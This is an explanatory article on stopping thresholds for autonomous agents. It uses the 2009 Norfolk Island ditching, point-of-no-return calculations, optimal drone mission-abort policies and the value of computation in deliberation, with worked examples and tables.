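# Stopping thresholds fixed in advance for autonomous agents when conditions worsen or resources run short

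## What is a stopping threshold fixed in advance?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that works through a task of many steps without a person directing each one. Examples include delivery drones, planetary landers, driverless cars, and language models that search files and run code for a user. Partway through its task, an agent may have less battery, time or money left than its designers planned for, or the weather may be getting worse, and it then has to go on, turn back or stop. The designers can settle that choice beforehand with a *stopping threshold*, a value of some monitored quantity at which the agent must abandon, divert or end its task. Or they can leave the choice to *in-flight judgement*, in which the agent weighs the situation at the time and decides whether to continue.

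Pilots faced this choice long before machines did, and an air ambulance flight on 18 November 2009 shows how it can go wrong. A small jet left Apia, in Samoa, for Norfolk Island, a remote Australian island in the Pacific, with six people on board, a good forecast for the destination and about 1,500 pounds less fuel than it could carry. The weather at the island then worsened. According to *Fuel planning event, weather-related event and ditching* (2017), the final report of the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, an officer in Fiji radioed the captain just after 0800 (Coordinated Universal Time) that unbroken cloud now lay 1,100 feet above the airfield, but the captain flew on. From about 0844 the jet could no longer reach Noumea, in New Caledonia, with its fuel reserves intact, and from about 0900 the same was true of Nadi, in Fiji. When the captain asked for the next weather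 report at 0904, conditions had worsened again but were still just good enough for landing, and he kept going. The crew made four approaches in the dark, could not land, and ditched the aircraft in the sea. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

On four earlier flights to the island, the captain had met better weather than forecast, and the previous night's landing had persuaded him that the automatic weather station there exaggerated the cloud. The ATSB judged that this was not generally true. It also suspected *plan continuation bias*, the tendency of crews to stick to a plan despite signs that they should change it. A threshold fixed in advance would have made his opinion of the weather station irrelevant, but whether that would have helped depends on how the threshold was designed.

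### The parts of a threshold

A hiker who decides at breakfast to turn back at two o'clock, wherever she is, has set a complete stopping threshold. It has a monitored quantity (the time of day), a value (two o'clock), a *fallback action*, which is what the agent does on reaching the threshold (walk back), and someone to carry out that action (the hiker). A machine's fallback action may be returning, landing, parking or submitting a partial answer, and the agent, a remote operator or separate software may carry it out.

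A threshold's value is meaningful only for a particular fallback. For the Norfolk Island flight, the ATSB calculated that the latest time to divert was 0833 for Nadi with an hour's fuel kept for circling there, 0844 for Noumea, and 0900 for Nadi without circling. These times span 27 minutes for the same aircraft and fuel load. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, makes a related criticism of the 1954 film *The High and the Mighty*, in which an airliner's navigator announces that they have just passed the point of no return. That point concerns only the ability to fly back to the departure airport, so it is of little use to a crew that would not choose to go back there anyway.

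The monitored quantity can be the resource itself or something in the surroundings. The Norfolk Island crew needed to monitor both their fuel, which determined how late they could still choose, and the cloud, which should have determined what they chose. A survey drone that has to come home regardless can rely on its battery reading alone.

### How firmly it holds

An *advisory threshold* marks where stopping is recommended but leaves the choice to the agent, like the fuel warning light in a car. An agent has no authority to pass a *binding threshold*, even if nothing prevents it from doing so. For example, a lorry driver who has used up the legal driving hours must park, even though the lorry could keep going. At an *enforced threshold*, a separate mechanism stops the agent whatever the agent decides, just as a prepaid phone call cuts off when the credit runs out. For a language-model agent,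 that mechanism is typically the *harness*, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and can end the run.

People can disagree about whether a threshold is binding or at most advisory, as the two Norfolk Island pilots did. Airports publish *alternate minima*, values of cloud height and visibility. A crew planning a flight into anything worse must arrange another airport or carry fuel to wait. Norfolk Island's minimum cloud height was 1,269 feet, and the cloud in the 0800 report was already below it. The first officer told the ATSB she thought a crew had to divert if it received a forecast below the minima before the point of no return. The captain thought diverting was not required. Australia's aviation regulator agreed with him, because the minima governed planning on the ground and no rule applied them in flight.

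The *landing minima*, which are lower, did bind the crew. Australian regulations forbid landing in worse conditions except in an emergency, and a crew on approach may not go below a set altitude, in this case 850 feet, unless they can see what they need to see. On the first approach neither pilot could see anything. The captain indicated that he would descend a little further, and nothing on board stopped him. The jet sank briefly to 770 feet before climbing away.

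A threshold can also allow a *one-way override*, which lets the agent stop earlier than the threshold requires but never later. If the hiker's turnaround time is two o'clock, she may turn back at noon because the weather looks bad, but she may not continue until three because the summit looks close.

### Reserves and errors

Most thresholds on a resource exist to protect a *reserve*, the part that the agent keeps back so that it can still complete the fallback action, like bus fare home kept in a separate pocket on a night out. Setting the threshold means balancing two kinds of mistake. A *false abort* stops a mission that would have succeeded, as when a family cancels a picnic because of a cloud that then passes. A *false continue* carries on with a mission that then fails, as when a driver passes the last petrol station before the desert and runs out of fuel. For a given quality of information,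 moving the threshold earlier causes more false aborts and fewer false continues. The theory of optimal abort policies can be used to find the best balance once someone has decided how bad each mistake is.

It is easier to detect when an agent continued but should have stopped (a false continue) than when it stopped but could have finished safely. *Energy-Aware Wind-Resilient Routing for Truck-Assisted Multi-UAV Delivery under Wind Uncertainty* (2026), a study of delivery drones that fly from a moving truck, sorts its trials into successes, return failures (the drone lacks the energy to get back safely) and safe aborts. It also tracks the minimum energy margin, which stays positive as long as the drone can still get back. The return failures are false continues. Without the abort, some of the safely aborted drones would have run out of charge and others would have delivered the parcel and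 returned, but the number of safe aborts doesn't show how many belong to each group. A simulation could rerun those trials without the abort. In the field, nobody learns what would have happened, so an operator who sees only crashes and safe returns will tend to underestimate how many deliveries are lost by setting the threshold too early.

### The point of no return

The point of no return in aviation is one example. SKYbrary's *Point of No Return (PNR)*, from an online aviation safety reference, defines it as the point beyond which an aircraft no longer has the fuel to return to the airfield it left. ANAC's *point of no return*, a glossary entry from Brazil's civil aviation agency, adds that the aircraft must get back with a given safety margin of fuel.

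The calculation takes three quantities. *E* is the usable endurance in hours, which SKYbrary obtains by subtracting the required minimum from the fuel at take-off and dividing the rest by the average hourly burn. *O* is the ground speed on the way out and *H* the ground speed on the way home. An aircraft that flies outward for *t* hours covers *O* × *t* miles and needs *O* × *t* / *H* hours to cover them again. Both legs have to fit into *E*:

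*t* + *O* × *t* / *H* = *E*, and therefore *t* = *E* × *H* / (*O* + *H*).

Multiplying the time by *O* gives a distance, which is the form used on Code7700, a reference site for pilots. If the aircraft burns fuel at a different rate on the way home, say after losing an engine, SKYbrary's formula is the available fuel divided by the sum of the fuel per mile out and per mile back.

If *E* = 5 hours, *O* = 100 knots and *H* = 150 knots, the latest turning time is 5 × 150 / 250 = 3 hours. The aircraft is then 300 nautical miles out and 2 hours from home. If the wind changes so that *H* falls to 100 knots, the latest turning time becomes 5 × 100 / 200 = 2.5 hours. The table shows what happens to a pilot who still turns back at 3 hours.

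| Speed home (*H*) | Latest turning time | Total flight after turning at 3 hours | Compared with 5 usable hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 knots | 3 h 20 min | 4 h 30 min | 30 minutes to spare |
| 150 knots | 3 h | 5 h | exactly enough |
| 100 knots | 2 h 30 min | 6 h | 1 hour short |

In the last row, the aircraft flies the final hour on its reserve. If the reserve lasts less than an hour, the aircraft does not reach its destination.

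### A number, a formula or a policy

A planner can fix a number, a formula or a full policy before departure. The simplest is a number, such as turning back at 3 hours. With a formula, such as *E* × *H* / (*O* + *H*), the agent calculates the turning time from the latest fuel and wind readings. A full policy is the most ambitious option and assigns an action to every situation the planner foresees, including a closed runway at home, a failed engine or a silent radio.

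The number became unsafe when the wind changed, but the formula adjusted the turning time to 2.5 hours without anyone having to use discretion. A rule can be fixed in advance without being rigid. The planner settled this one before take-off, and the turning time still changed with the weather.

A fixed number can be made safer by choosing it for the worst case. Turning back at 2.5 hours is safe for any homeward speed of 100 knots or more. But when the speed home is 150 knots, the aircraft gives up half an hour of outward flight, and if the target lies within that half-hour, turning back is a false abort. *Autonomous Recharging and Flight Mission Planning for Battery-operated Autonomous Drones* (2017) takes a similar approach. Its preset threshold is the smallest charge with which a drone can reach the nearest charging station from any site, and when the wind is uncertain, its algorithms plan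 for the worst wind in the given range. Energy use generally rose as that range widened.

Drone researchers also set thresholds by formula. In *Optimizing Age of Trust and Throughput in Multi-Hop UAV-Aided IoT Networks* (2025), a drone flies between ground devices to verify them and must return once its charge falls below the energy needed to reach the next location and fly from there to base, so the threshold varies with its position and next destination. *Energy Aware and Safe Path Planning for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) starts the return flight when the share of the battery already used passes a limit calculated from a deliberate overestimate of the remaining distance home. The limit also stays below the level of discharge that would damage the battery. *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics* (2019) combines a flat 30% safety threshold,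 which it credits to NASA, with a forecast. Before flying to the next wind turbine, the drone uses the state of the battery and the wind to predict the charge that will remain after the trip and one inspection.

The most important input to the point-of-no-return calculation, *H*, is a guess. The aircraft can measure *O*, but *H* belongs to a leg it has not flown yet. The pilot may also learn of a change in *H* too late. If the pilot learns after 2 hours 45 minutes that *H* has dropped to 100, the formula gives a turning time that passed 15 minutes earlier, and even an immediate turn leaves the aircraft half an hour short. This is why the drone planners pad their inputs and why a formula with live data still needs a reserve.

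An agent can still exercise judgement by choosing the inputs to a fixed formula. The Norfolk Island captain believed that his engines were burning about 1,100 pounds of fuel an hour, while the ATSB estimated 1,310. When the investigators reran the calculation with his figures and method, the last moment to divert to Noumea came out at about 0852, eight minutes later than their own answer. To remove the agent's judgement altogether, a planner has to fix the source of each reading as well as the formula.

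The way the captain used the calculation was a worse weakness. The operator's manual required captains to calculate the point of no return before the flight, then update it after the climb and again before reaching it. He reportedly checked from time to time whether he could still divert, which didn't give him a deadline to prepare for. From 0848 to 0901 the crew were busy with the route and fuel for their next flight. If they had requested the weather before 0856, they would have received the 0830 report, which showed cloud below the landing minima, and the ATSB thought they would then probably have diverted. Software can recalculate the point of no return every few seconds, even when the crew are busy, but someone still has to connect it to weather data.

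After the accident the operator moved partway towards a policy. ATSB's *Operator's risk controls for in-flight fuel management* lists the new rules for flights of more than three hours. Crews had to complete a chart of planned against actual fuel burn, and to obtain weather updates for the destination and the alternates within 90 minutes of departure, at each point of no return and before descent. These rules specify what a crew must know and when, but not how bad a report must be before the crew diverts, so the captain still makes the central decision. A full policy would set that threshold and include a rule for when no report arrives. It would still not cover situations that nobody listed, in which the agent would have to rely on judgement or on a default that its designers chose without those situations in mind.

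### What is running out

A threshold that suits one resource, such as fuel, battery charge, time, money or computation, can be wrong for another, partly because an agent can replenish some resources mid-mission but not others. An ordinary aircraft over the ocean cannot refuel. A drone with charging stations along its route can recharge, so its threshold should reserve enough charge to reach the nearest station, and hitting that threshold interrupts the mission without ending it. Money and computation are even easier to replenish because an owner can raise the budget with a message, but the limit then holds only if the owner refuses requests to raise it. Nobody can replenish time, although whoever set a deadline can sometimes move it.

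Stopping can itself use up the resource. Flying home burns fuel, for example, so a reserve is kept for it. The extreme case is abandoning a landing after touchdown, because the pilot has to take off again, which requires speed and runway, and braking has been using up both. *Point of No Return* (Rosenkrans, 2011) describes simulations of this by Nihad Daidzic, an aviation professor at Minnesota State University. In one, a business jet touches down at 120 knots and has its nose wheel on the ground 1,500 feet along a slippery runway. The pilot has about 11 seconds, during which the jet slows to 77 knots, before taking off again becomes impossible. Touching down more than 3,000 feet along leaves about 3 seconds. Once take-off is no longer possible, Daidzic advises staying on the ground and accepting that the jet may run off the end, because a failed take-off would be far worse. A threshold of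 this sort marks the last moment at which aborting is still the safer choice. After it, an agent that treats aborting as always safe will choose the more dangerous option.

Computation has this feature in a milder form. A language-model agent with a limited number of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, needs some to write up a partial answer, but it also uses tokens to decide whether to stop.

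## When is a threshold the best rule for abandoning a mission?

The point of no return is the latest point at which a crew can turn back, but it does not determine whether they should. A crew with plenty of fuel may have good reason to turn back, and a crew with a fault may do better to finish a flight that is nearly over. *Optimal stopping*, a branch of probability theory, deals with this choice. At each moment, the agent compares the value of stopping now with the expected value of continuing, assuming that it also chooses well later, and stops when stopping is worth more.

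Suppose someone has to sell a car within three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be any amount up to £1,000. She can't return to an offer she has refused. On the third day she must take whatever she is offered, which is £500 on average, so on the second day she should accept anything above £500. If she reaches the second day, she can therefore expect £625 on average, because half the time she accepts an offer averaging £750 and half the time she waits and gets an average of £500. So on the first day she should accept only offers above £625. She can work out both cut-offs before the first offer by reasoning backwards from the deadline.

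A threshold is the best rule when one number sums up everything that matters to the choice, and when a rise in that number can change the better option from continuing to stopping only once. For a mission that might fail, this means the value of continuing must drop faster than the value of stopping as the danger grows. The threshold may still change over time, as the seller's does. But if bad conditions make stopping dangerous too, continuing can become the better option again as the danger grows, and the agent then needs a more complicated rule.

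### A drone that may be defective

A drone shows signs of a fault, and its controller has to choose, once, between finishing the mission and flying home. The choice depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the drone is defective
- *λ*, the rate at which a defective drone fails, per minute
- *t*, the minutes it needs to finish the mission and land
- *r*, the minutes it needs to return if it aborts
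- *V*, the value of a completed mission
- *C*, the cost of losing the drone

Assume that a healthy drone does not fail. A defective one crashes within *t* minutes with probability 1 − e^(−*λt*). If the drone continues, it earns *V* unless it crashes, and a crash costs both the drone and the mission. If it aborts, it gives up *V* for certain but risks a crash only on the way home. The expected values are:

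Continue: *V* − *p*(1 − e^(−*λt*))(*C* + *V*)

Abort: −*p*(1 − e^(−*λr*))*C*

Aborting is better when

*p* > *V* / [(1 − e^(−*λt*))(*C* + *V*) − (1 − e^(−*λr*))*C*].

If the right-hand side is above 1, no probability is high enough to justify aborting. The table uses *V* = 1, *C* = 10, *r* = 10 minutes and *λ* = 0.05 per minute, so a defective drone lasts 20 minutes on average.

| Minutes left to finish | Abort if the chance of a defect exceeds |
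|---|---|
| 40 | 18% |
| 30 | 22% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 15 | 53% |
| 12 | 97% |
| 10 | never |

A controller that always aborted at 50% would be wrong at both ends of this table. With 40 minutes left, it would continue at 40% when it should turn back, and with 12 minutes left, it would abort at 60% when it should finish. The right cut-off depends on the time left, but a planner can calculate every cut-off in the table before take-off.

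In the last row, finishing takes no longer than returning, so aborting gives up the mission without making the drone any safer. This is true however expensive the drone is. Even when a defect is certain, aborting is the better choice only if finishing would take at least ln(1 + *V*/*C*)/*λ* minutes longer than returning, which is 1.9 minutes with these numbers.

The formula compares aborting now with never aborting, so it leaves out the option of deciding later and sets the cut-off too low when better information is about to arrive. Suppose the drone has 40 minutes left and a 20% chance of being defective. In five minutes a self-test will reveal its condition for certain, and until then it will stay ten minutes from home. Aborting now is worth −0.79 and finishing regardless is worth −0.90, so under the formula the drone should abort. But waiting for the test, then finishing if the drone is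 healthy and returning if it isn't, is worth −0.26. Taking the test into account raises the cut-off for aborting now from 18% to 43%.

### Deciding from unreliable signals

A real controller has to estimate *p* from instruments that are sometimes wrong, and it can choose again every minute. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) solves this version of the problem. The craft starts healthy, may fail directly or become defective first, and never returns to a better state. The controller sees a failure at once, but it can't see whether a working craft is healthy or defective. It only receives a signal at regular intervals, and some signals are more likely from a defective craft.

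The controller combines these signals into a *belief state*, its current probabilities for the conditions it can't observe. In the paper's drone example, the signal is a green or red light. A healthy drone shows red 26.3% of the time and a defective one 89.9% of the time. If the chance of a defect is 10%, one red light raises it to 28%, a second to 56% and a third to 82%, ignoring the small chance that a defect develops in between. A green light would instead lower the 10% to 1.5%. When the drone is very probably healthy, one red light therefore still leaves a defect unlikely, but several in a row make it likely.

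At each signal, the controller compares two expected costs:

- Aborting costs the value of the mission, plus the cost of the craft multiplied by the probability that it fails on the way back.
- Continuing costs the mission and the craft together, multiplied by the probability of failure before the next signal, plus the expected cost of making the better choice when that signal arrives.

As with the car, the calculation starts at the end and works backwards. A defect's age may matter, which makes this difficult. A bearing that has been grinding for an hour may be closer to breaking than one that started a minute ago, so the controller would have to track a probability for every moment the defect could have begun.

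Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the defective state with a chain of short stages. Within a stage, the chance of moving on is the same at every moment, so the controller doesn't need to know how long the craft has been there. The current stage gives a rough estimate of the defect's age. The resulting failure times follow a mixture of Erlang distributions, which can approximate almost any other distribution with enough stages. Sun and colleagues also prove that as the stages become shorter and more numerous, the decisions converge on the optimal ones for the original problem.

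With a single defective stage, the belief state is just the probability of a defect, but with 20 or 50 stages it is a long list of probabilities, and a single cut-off is not enough. The best rule for when to abort is then a boundary, which the paper defines by limits on how far the current belief is from certainty that the craft is in the worst stage. These limits depend on the time and on how the remaining probability is spread over the other stages.

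The planner can compute the boundary in advance, however complicated it is. For the drone example, this took an average of 5.75 hours with the paper's algorithm and 63 hours with a standard one. The drone then only has to update its belief and look up what to do. The precomputed rule is a full policy in the sense of the previous section.

### When a defective craft should carry on

Sun and colleagues prove that there is a time after which aborting is never worthwhile, whatever the signals show, because the mission is nearly finished. The drone formula likewise rules out aborting once fewer than about 11.9 minutes remain. Similar reasoning leads pilots to continue a take-off, even with a failed engine, once they are above their decision speed. The proof assumes that a defective craft becomes no less likely to fail as its defect ages. If some defects are most dangerous at the start, the proof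 doesn't apply and there may be no such time.

The paper divides the mission before that time into two stages. In the early stage, the controller should abort whenever the probability of a defect exceeds a single cut-off. In the middle stage, it should abort only if that probability falls within an interval whose upper end is below 1. A controller that is sure of the defect should then continue, even though it should turn back if it is less sure. The paper's reason is that a craft close to failure would probably fail on the way home too, so it may as well try to finish.

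The one-time formula has no such upper end. The value of each option falls in a straight line as *p* rises, and two straight lines cross only once. The paper allows the middle stage to be empty, and proves that it is empty when returning takes no time.

For a single mission, the middle stage is arguably always empty. The model counts a mission as successful only if the craft also gets home, so the choice late in the mission depends on whether the craft would survive the extra minutes needed to finish. A craft in the worst condition is the least likely to survive them. If aborting is right for any craft at that point, it is also right for the one in the worst condition, even though that craft will probably crash either way.

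The paper's reasoning works better when the drone can secure its reward before it lands. In an extended version of the model, a craft has several tasks, and completed tasks keep their value even if it later crashes. Suppose an inspection drone can transmit its pictures in five minutes and then needs ten minutes to fly home, again with *V* = 1 and *C* = 10. If it has a defect that lets it last 20 minutes on average, it should go home immediately, which is worth −3.93, compared with −4.50 for transmitting first. If the defect gives it only two minutes on average, it should stay and try to transmit, which is worth −9.91, compared with −9.93 for going home. It will almost certainly crash, but it has an 8% chance of sending the pictures first. A healthy drone should also stay, so only the drone with the milder defect should abort.

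### How much the better rule saves

Sun and colleagues tested their method on a simulated drone that inspects power lines 8 kilometres from its base. The drone takes 25 minutes to fly out, inspects for 135 minutes and needs at most 25 minutes to get home. An uncompleted mission costs 2,000 units, and a crash costs 2,000 more. The light described above updates once a minute, using a statistical model that compares the drone's speed along three axes, and its pitch and yaw rates, with the values they should have.

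The paper compares its policy with several simpler ones over 10,000 simulated missions each. One rule aborts after a set number of alarms within a set period. Another aborts if a cautious estimate of the craft's remaining life is shorter than the time left in the mission. The numbers in both rules were tuned to give the lowest cost. A third policy is optimal for a simpler model with only three states, in which a defect's age makes no difference.

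The comparison used two patterns of failure. In the first, a defective drone becomes steadily more likely to fail. In the second, failures peak twice, because half the defects tend to destroy the drone after about 30 minutes and the rest after more than two and a half hours.

| Policy | Average cost, steadily rising risk | Average cost, two peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1,013 | 1,116 |
| Alarm count | 1,063 (+4.9%) | 1,293 (+15.8%) |
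| Predicted remaining life | 1,090 (+7.5%) | 1,249 (+11.8%) |
| Simple three-state model | 1,063 (+4.9%) | 1,295 (+16.0%) |

The simple model does worst with two peaks because it treats a drone that has been defective for an hour like one that has just developed a fault. The older defect has probably outlasted the first peak, so that drone may be safer for the moment. With two peaks, the drone completed 69% of missions and crashed in 25% under the full method, compared with 62% and 27% under the simple model. Using the defect's age therefore reduced both crashes and uncompleted missions. Moving a cut-off usually reduces one but increases the other, so the full method's advantage isn't just greater caution.

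The paper reports that the simpler model costs nearly 20% more in two-peaked runs where an uncompleted mission costs 8,000 instead of 2,000. The average cost in those runs is 3,280 with the simpler model and 2,797 with the other, so the difference is closer to 17%.

Sensor quality made little difference. Raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 30% increased the full method's average cost by only about 2% under either failure pattern. The light reports every minute, so the controller has many chances to correct a misleading reading. In this simulation, a planner would gain more from learning how defects develop than from buying a better sensor.

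These savings probably overstate what an operator would get. The method used the same failure pattern that generated the simulated failures, and no operator knows the true pattern so well. The simulations also made failures far more common than they are in practice, because otherwise most runs would have had none. Real drones rarely develop a defect, so the saving per mission would be much smaller.

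### Simpler rules

Most earlier research assumed a particular form of rule and looked for the best numbers to put in it. Myers (2009), in *Probability of Loss Assessment of Critical k-Out-of-n:G Systems*, studied aircraft systems with spare components, in which certain failures require the crew to end the mission and begin a recovery phase. According to Karimi, Tavangar and Finkelstein (2025), in *New Optimal Mission Abort Policies for Coherent Systems Using Signature*, this work founded the field by proving that such a policy makes losing the system less likely. Their own policy is to abort after a set number of components have failed. A higher number makes the mission more likely to succeed but leaves fewer working components for the return if the mission is aborted.

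Other rules add a time limit. *Mission abort policy balancing the uncompleted mission penalty and system loss risk* (2018) describes a rule that aborts the mission after a chosen number of environmental shocks, but only if the last of them comes early enough in the mission. Cha, Finkelstein and Levitin (2018), in *Optimal mission abort policy for partially repairable heterogeneous systems*, also optimise two numbers, *m* and *ξ*. Sun and colleagues say the craft aborts after *m* warnings if more than *ξ* of the mission remains, but Karimi and colleagues describe *m* as a count of minor repairs.

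Qiu and Cui (2019), in *Gamma process based optimal mission abort policy*, use a drone to illustrate two other thresholds, based on how far the craft has deteriorated and how long it has been defective. Sun and colleagues also credit the pair with a rule that aborts at the first sign of a defect if enough of the mission remains. A 2020 drone study by Yang, Sun and Ye also used early-warning signals, but Sun and colleagues point out that it did not allow for false or missed alarms.

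The time limits in these rules have theoretical support, since the best policy also stops aborting near the end. A fixed warning count is harder to defend, because the right number changes during the flight. The drone in the earlier table has a 10% chance of a defect and the red and green lights described above. With 40 minutes left, one red light is enough to pass the 18% cut-off, but with 12 minutes left the cut-off is 97%, and passing it takes five red lights in a row. A rule that always requires three would keep the drone flying too long with 40 minutes left and turn it back too soon with 12.

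Sun and colleagues object that aborting on a confirmed defect ignores the upper end of their interval. This matters mainly when the craft can secure part of its reward before landing. A more general problem is that waiting for confirmation takes too long. The drone with 40 minutes left should turn back at 18%, long before the defect could be confirmed. If the planner knows for certain that there is a defect, though, the one-time formula gives exactly this rule of aborting when enough time remains. *Optimal Condition-Based Mission Abort Decisions* treats this easier case, in which the controller can see the defect. The paper formulates it as an optimal stopping problem based on how long the defect has lasted, and tests several intuitive rules.

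A simple rule may still be good enough. When the risk rose steadily, counting alarms cost only 4.9% more than the full method, and an operator can read and check the rule's two numbers. When the risk had two peaks, the extra cost was three times as large, so the choice of rule depends on how defects develop in the particular craft.

### What the planner has to know

All these calculations need a failure model, and the choice of model can change the answer considerably. With 40 minutes left, the drone's cut-off is 18% if *λ* is 0.05 and 37% if *λ* is 0.01. To tell those two rates apart, an operator needs records of defective drones, including how long each kept flying, but reliable drones produce few such records. Planners can update the model as evidence comes in, as *Adaptive Mission Abort Planning Integrating Bayesian Parameter Learning* does, or choose a policy that performs tolerably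 across several plausible models. Sun and colleagues suggest both as future work.

Sun and colleagues allow for wrong sensor signals, but they also assume that the error rates are known and that each error is independent of the last. A light that sticks on green breaks the second assumption. Every minute it would seem to supply new evidence that the drone was healthy, and the calculated chance of a defect would fall towards zero. A constant bias is easier to deal with, since a planner who knows its size can correct for it. Levitin and Xing (2026) note in *Optimizing Mission Abort Policy with Threshold Voting of Imperfect Shock Detectors* that most rules based on counting shocks make the stronger assumption that detection is perfect.

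Flying home may also raise a drone's failure rate, which Sun and colleagues assume is unchanged by the return. If a drone with a weak motor has to climb over a ridge to get back, their calculation will overstate how safe it is to abort.

The planner must also decide what the mission and the drone are worth, though only the ratio of the two values affects the cut-off. If the drone is worth 100 times as much as the mission instead of ten times, the cut-off with 40 minutes left falls from 18% to 2%. If the mission is worth more than about three and a half times as much as the drone, as it might be when the drone is carrying blood to a dying patient, the drone should continue even when it is certainly defective. Sun and colleagues call the cost of a failed mission subjective and try values from 500 to 8,000. A planner who would rather not assign a value to losing the drone can require a minimum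 chance of survival instead, but that requirement implies a value too, because a stricter one means giving up more missions to save each drone.

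## What changes when deliberation uses up the resource?

Sun and colleagues' algorithm needed 5.75 hours to compute an abort policy for a mission of about three hours. A planner on the ground can wait that long, but a drone that started the same calculation in the air would land or crash before finishing it. An agent that deliberates during the mission also uses up battery charge, minutes or tokens that it needs for the task. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that the resources an agent uses up on *metareasoning*, or reasoning about how to reason, are no longer available for carrying out the solution. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, describes the same problem in robots, which perform worse if they try to find the best action in every situation.

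### The value of a computation

In work published between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each piece of thinking as an action with its own value. This *value of computation*, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates it, is the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss caused by the thinking, which for an agent in a hurry comes mostly from delay. The agent should think for as long as some computation has a positive value, then act.

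Suppose a delivery drone must either fly on or turn back. Turning back is worth £0. Flying on earns £40 if the wind ahead is light and loses £60 if it is strong. Both are equally likely, so flying on is worth −£10 on average and the drone should turn back. But it could first run a simulation that reveals the wind for certain. It would then fly on only if the wind was light, which is worth £20 on average, or £20 more than deciding without the simulation. If the drone hovers while the simulation runs, and hovering costs £3 a minute, a four-minute simulation gains £8 overall and is worth running. An eight-minute simulation loses £4 overall, so the drone should turn back at once.

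A less accurate simulation justifies a shorter wait:

| How often the simulation is right | Improvement in the decision | Longest wait worth making |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £20 | 6 min 40 s |
| 80% | £10 | 3 min 20 s |
| 60% | £0 | none |

In the last row, the drone still learns something about the wind. But even after a forecast of light wind, flying on is worth no more than turning back, so the simulation can't improve the decision.

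The price of £3 a minute applies only if the drone can still get home afterwards. If it has only three minutes of charge to spare, a four-minute simulation leaves it unable to return. Deliberation therefore costs far more near the point of no return, which is a reason to give the drone a rule in advance that it can apply there without further calculation.

*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) applies the value of computation to a program that plays Othello. The program repeatedly took the computational step with the highest expected net value, and made its move when no step's expected net value was positive. Against a standard program that searched six moves deep, it won six games out of eight while examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, and counting positions leaves out the work of choosing which ones to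 examine. Russell reduced that work by approximating some of the formulas and precomputing tables for others.

### Why agents need shortcuts

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so it also uses up the agent's resources. Russell and Wefald recognised that choosing the best sequence of computations is intractable, according to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018). In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm proved that three versions of the problem that most real systems would face are computationally hard.

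A common shortcut is to assume that the agent will do at most one more computation. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, point out that this tends to make an agent stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one result. Suppose the drone has a rough simulation that takes ten seconds, costs 50p and is right 60% of the time. One run is worthless, as the table shows, so an agent that looks one step ahead turns back immediately. But if two independent runs both forecast light wind, the chance of light wind rises to 69% and flying on is worth about £9. Both runs forecast light wind 26% of the time, so doing two runs improves the decision by £2.40 on average and costs £1.

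The ideal rule has a different drawback, which is that it sets no firm limit on thinking. Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the drone, this limits the average to £20 divided by £3 per minute, or 6 minutes 40 seconds. On a particular occasion, however, the results may keep cancelling out. The decision is then as open as it was at the start, so another computation is worth as much as before and the agent should continue regardless of what it has already spent. In rare cases it will spend more on the decision than the decision is worth. An agent that can always pay for another minute can accept this, but a drone with a finite battery has to take its remaining charge into account.

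For some problems, a planner can prove a limit on deliberation in advance. Suppose an agent must choose between a safe option and a risky one whose chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. It can simulate the risky option as often as it likes, but each simulation reduces its final payoff by 1% of the value of a success. Hay and colleagues derive a bound of 22 simulations for this case. A cap of 22 would never constrain an agent that follows the ideal rule, but it would stop one that has miscalculated. The agent may often do best to stop sooner, so the cap can make it stop but never makes it continue.

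### Answers that improve with time

A designer can reduce the harm from stopping, rather than calculate when to stop, by ensuring that the agent always has some answer ready. *Anytime algorithms* produce better answers the longer they run, and there are two kinds. An *interruptible algorithm* can give its current answer at any moment, while a *contract algorithm* must be given its running time in advance and may have no answer until that time is up. Interruptible algorithms are more convenient to use, but Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, note that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain.

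A designer can turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one by running it repeatedly, with more time on each run, and keeping the answer from the longest finished run. Bernstein and colleagues credit Russell and Zilberstein (1991) with the schedule that doubles the time on each run (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends, because the agent has used the time but doesn't have that run's answer yet.

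| Length of current run | Time at which it ends | Longest run already finished | Time spent / longest finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

An agent that knew it had 15 units could have used them all on one run. An agent interrupted just before 15 units has the answer from its 4-unit run, so it has spent 3.75 times as long as that answer required. This ratio approaches 4 as schedules get longer. A schedule's worst-case ratio is called its *acceleration ratio* because the agent's processor would have to be that many times faster to make up for not knowing the deadline.

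Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, studied how best to sequence the runs, and Bernstein and colleagues credit them with the proof that no schedule on a single processor has a ratio below 4. To see why, suppose each run multiplies the total time spent so far by *c*. If the total is *H* at the end of one run, that run took *H*(1 − 1/*c*). Just before the next run ends, the agent has spent *cH*, so the ratio is

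*cH* / [*H*(1 − 1/*c*)] = *c*² / (*c* − 1).

This is 4.5 when *c* is 1.5, 4 when *c* is 2, and 4.5 when *c* is 3. If growth is slower than doubling, the agent spends too much time on short runs that it will soon replace, and if growth is faster, it waits too long for the next answer.

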